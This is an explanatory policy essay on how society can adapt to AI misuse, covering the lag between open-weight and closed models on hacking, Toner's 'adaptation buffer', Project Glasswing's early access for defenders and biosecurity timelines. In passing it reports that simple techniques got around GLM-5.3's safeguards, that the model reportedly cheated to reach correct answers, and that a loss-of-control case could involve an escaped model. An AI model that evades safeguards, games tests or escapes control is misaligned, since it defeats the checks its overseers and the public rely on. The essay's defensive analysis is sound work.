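Bernardi and colleagues describe five steps that lead to harm: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Licences and release orders act on the first two steps, while adaptation addresses the last three by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm, or remedying the damage.

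Suppose a terrorist group downloads an open-weight model and plans to use it to shut down a region's electricity grid.

- **Avoid:** Governments agree to help one another trace and prosecute such groups, and the grid operator watches its network for intruders. Terrorists may fear punishment less than a state would, so detection probably matters more here.
- **Defend:** The group attacks anyway. The operator has already used AI to find and repair flaws in its software, and it warns other operators so that the same method fails elsewhere.
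- **Remedy:** The attack succeeds and the power goes out. Hospitals switch to generators, engineers restart the grid as they have practised, and a compensation scheme spreads the losses.

Avoidance, defence and remedies do not have to work perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoidance prevents half of all attacks, defence stops 80% of the rest, and remedies remove three-quarters of the damage from those that succeed. The expected damage falls to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 2.5% of what it would have been. However, an attacker who also disabled the hospitals' generators would make the layers fail together.

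Adaptation can be slow, however. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking took decades to implement after people widely understood the danger.

### How long defenders have

New abilities usually appear first in closed models, whose developers can watch for misuse. Defenders have roughly as long to prepare as an open-weight model takes to catch up.

Epoch AI, a research institute, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It estimates this lag with an index that combines many tests of general ability.

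*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares the hacking ability of open and closed models. It matches open models with closed ones that performed similarly and compares their release dates. On 70 narrow tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

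AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and the simulated networks have no active defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than the results suggest.

Other estimates are mostly longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study that found a lag of 5.7 months on hacking tasks. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, put the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Defenders would still be wise to plan for the shorter estimates, since preparing too late would hurt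 them much more than preparing too early.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview provided an early test of these estimates. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests of attacks on part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks and refused none. This was Irregular's strongest result so far for an open-weight model.

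A broader comparison is less alarming. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If we count back from August, those models predate Mythos Preview.

### Using the time as a buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She is responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping AI that could be catastrophically misused away from malicious groups.

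Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Governments can keep track of who builds the most advanced models because these always need enormous computing clusters, but a fixed ability keeps getting cheaper to develop. She asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land had enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would catch a smaller share of the dangerous ones.

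Toner would therefore treat any delay as time to prepare. The buffer starts when people can clearly foresee an ability and ends when it becomes widely available:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

Suppose a closed model gains an ability in April and an open one matches it in September. Defenders who learn of the ability in April have five months to prepare. If tests in January had shown that it was coming, they would have eight, and if the open developer also waited until November to release its model, they would have ten. Toner supports both earlier warning and limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, but thinks that trying to prevent that spread indefinitely would be ineffective and would require invasive surveillance.

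In the meantime, governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, pay for defensive software built with the best models, and plan for recovery from a large attack. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Governments may waste the time they have, however. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

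### Giving defenders access first

Anthropic tried to create such a buffer with Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview first to organisations that secure important software. The roughly 50 initial partners used the model to scan their own code for flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). OpenAI had been preparing a trusted-access programme since December 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In September 2026 it limited the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers.

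AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* independently confirmed that the model was more capable than earlier ones, finding a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. It is less clear how exclusive the defenders' lead was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after the Mythos announcement, though OpenAI could still monitor its users and block their requests.

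Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the partners' figure comes from only 33 organisations and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches by early October. That is about one patch for every 14 or 15 vulnerabilities.

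Outsiders can check only part of this. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public record marked 217 of 37,966 reported findings, or about 0.6%, as fixed by November. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the count as a sign of how little the project had achieved. But the count seems to cover Anthropic's own searches of open-source software and to leave out what partners repaired in their own products, so it doesn't disprove the figure of 9,300.

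The count does show that checking the findings holds up the work. At one hour each, checking alone would take one person about 20 years of full-time work for all 37,966 findings. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and some of the reports are wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Mozilla had a better experience. It fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits more capable models and better techniques for directing them. Mozilla also has paid staff who can repair Firefox and send updates straight to users.

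Nobody knows how many attacks the head start prevented. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with discovering 442 vulnerabilities in the public catalogue and found that attackers had exploited only two. That may be because the fixes came in time or because criminals had easier targets.

Z.ai gave defenders much less time. It delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, since publishing them is irreversible, and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), found that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

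### Why biology needs more time

A vaccine takes much longer to reach people than a software fix, even in an emergency. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the UK authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. That was exceptionally fast, but 11 months is still longer than any of the lags estimated above. AISI warns that its cyber results are not evidence about other abilities, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

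| | Attack on the electricity grid | Engineered pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Detect intruders, prosecute attackers | Screen DNA orders and customers |
| Defend | Find and repair software flaws | Detect outbreaks early, distribute masks |
| Remedy | Backup power, practised restarts | Treatments, vaccines to stop further spread |
| Main delay | Checking and installing fixes | Clinical trials, production, vaccination |

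DNA screening is one of the quicker biological measures. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genome usually has to order pieces of DNA from specialised companies. Screening software compares each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens, and staff investigate the customer if the software finds a match. A buyer can try to split the order between several companies or find one that doesn't screen. Voluntary screening has the same weakness as voluntary AI standards, since companies can choose not to take part. The 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, included screening rules.

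Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens. These measures are useful whichever pathogen appears, so governments can start before they know what an attacker might make. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

### When attacks are cheap or sudden

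Some attacks cost far less than the defence against them. A repair can help an attacker because it reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists research in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Mythos Preview built attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches.

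One fix can protect everyone who uses the software, so cheap attacks don't always favour the attacker. If Mozilla shortens the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, the $1,000 attack has fewer victims. Software companies used to aim only at making attacks expensive, because eliminating them seemed unrealistic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders now "have a chance to win, decisively". That is more plausible for a browser than for a hospital whose old equipment no longer gets updates. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays a critic's point that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. A hospital with outdated equipment would have to rely more on isolating its machines and keeping offline copies of its records.

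A loss-of-control accident may leave no time to adapt. Toner explicitly excludes it from her argument because people have long experience of malicious users with new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues consider a slower version, in which companies and governments gradually hand important decisions to AI. Society could respond by requiring human approval, auditing decisions and removing systems that cause harm. Protection against a sudden loss of control has to come mainly before training or release. Some defences would still help, because repaired software is harder for an escaped model to break into, which is also part of the case for careful developers deploying AI defensively. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it.

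### Unequal access, and defence as an excuse

Early access favours organisations that an AI company already knows, and these tend to be large. A small water company is unlikely to be among the first 50 partners, though it may run the most vulnerable equipment. Anthropic's revised programme, announced in October, partly addresses this by letting open-source maintainers, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers with a record of finding flaws apply for its defensive tier. Only organisations can apply to test other systems' defences by attacking them, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet applicants for the least restricted tier.

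Small organisations also benefit when a large one repairs software they share, but not if the flaw is in their own system or nobody there has time to install the update. Governments could pay for repairing those systems and installing updates. They could also publish the criteria for early access, so that a company doesn't decide alone who gets protection.

A developer could also use society's defences as an excuse to release a dangerous model. Adaptation doesn't justify this, because a careless release leaves defenders less time to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI and recommend releasing frontier models in stages. A regulator could apply this reasoning by asking for evidence that defences are already in place. For example, a developer that claimed hospitals could withstand attacks using its model would have to show how many hospitals had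 installed the relevant fixes, rather than how many flaws its partners had found.
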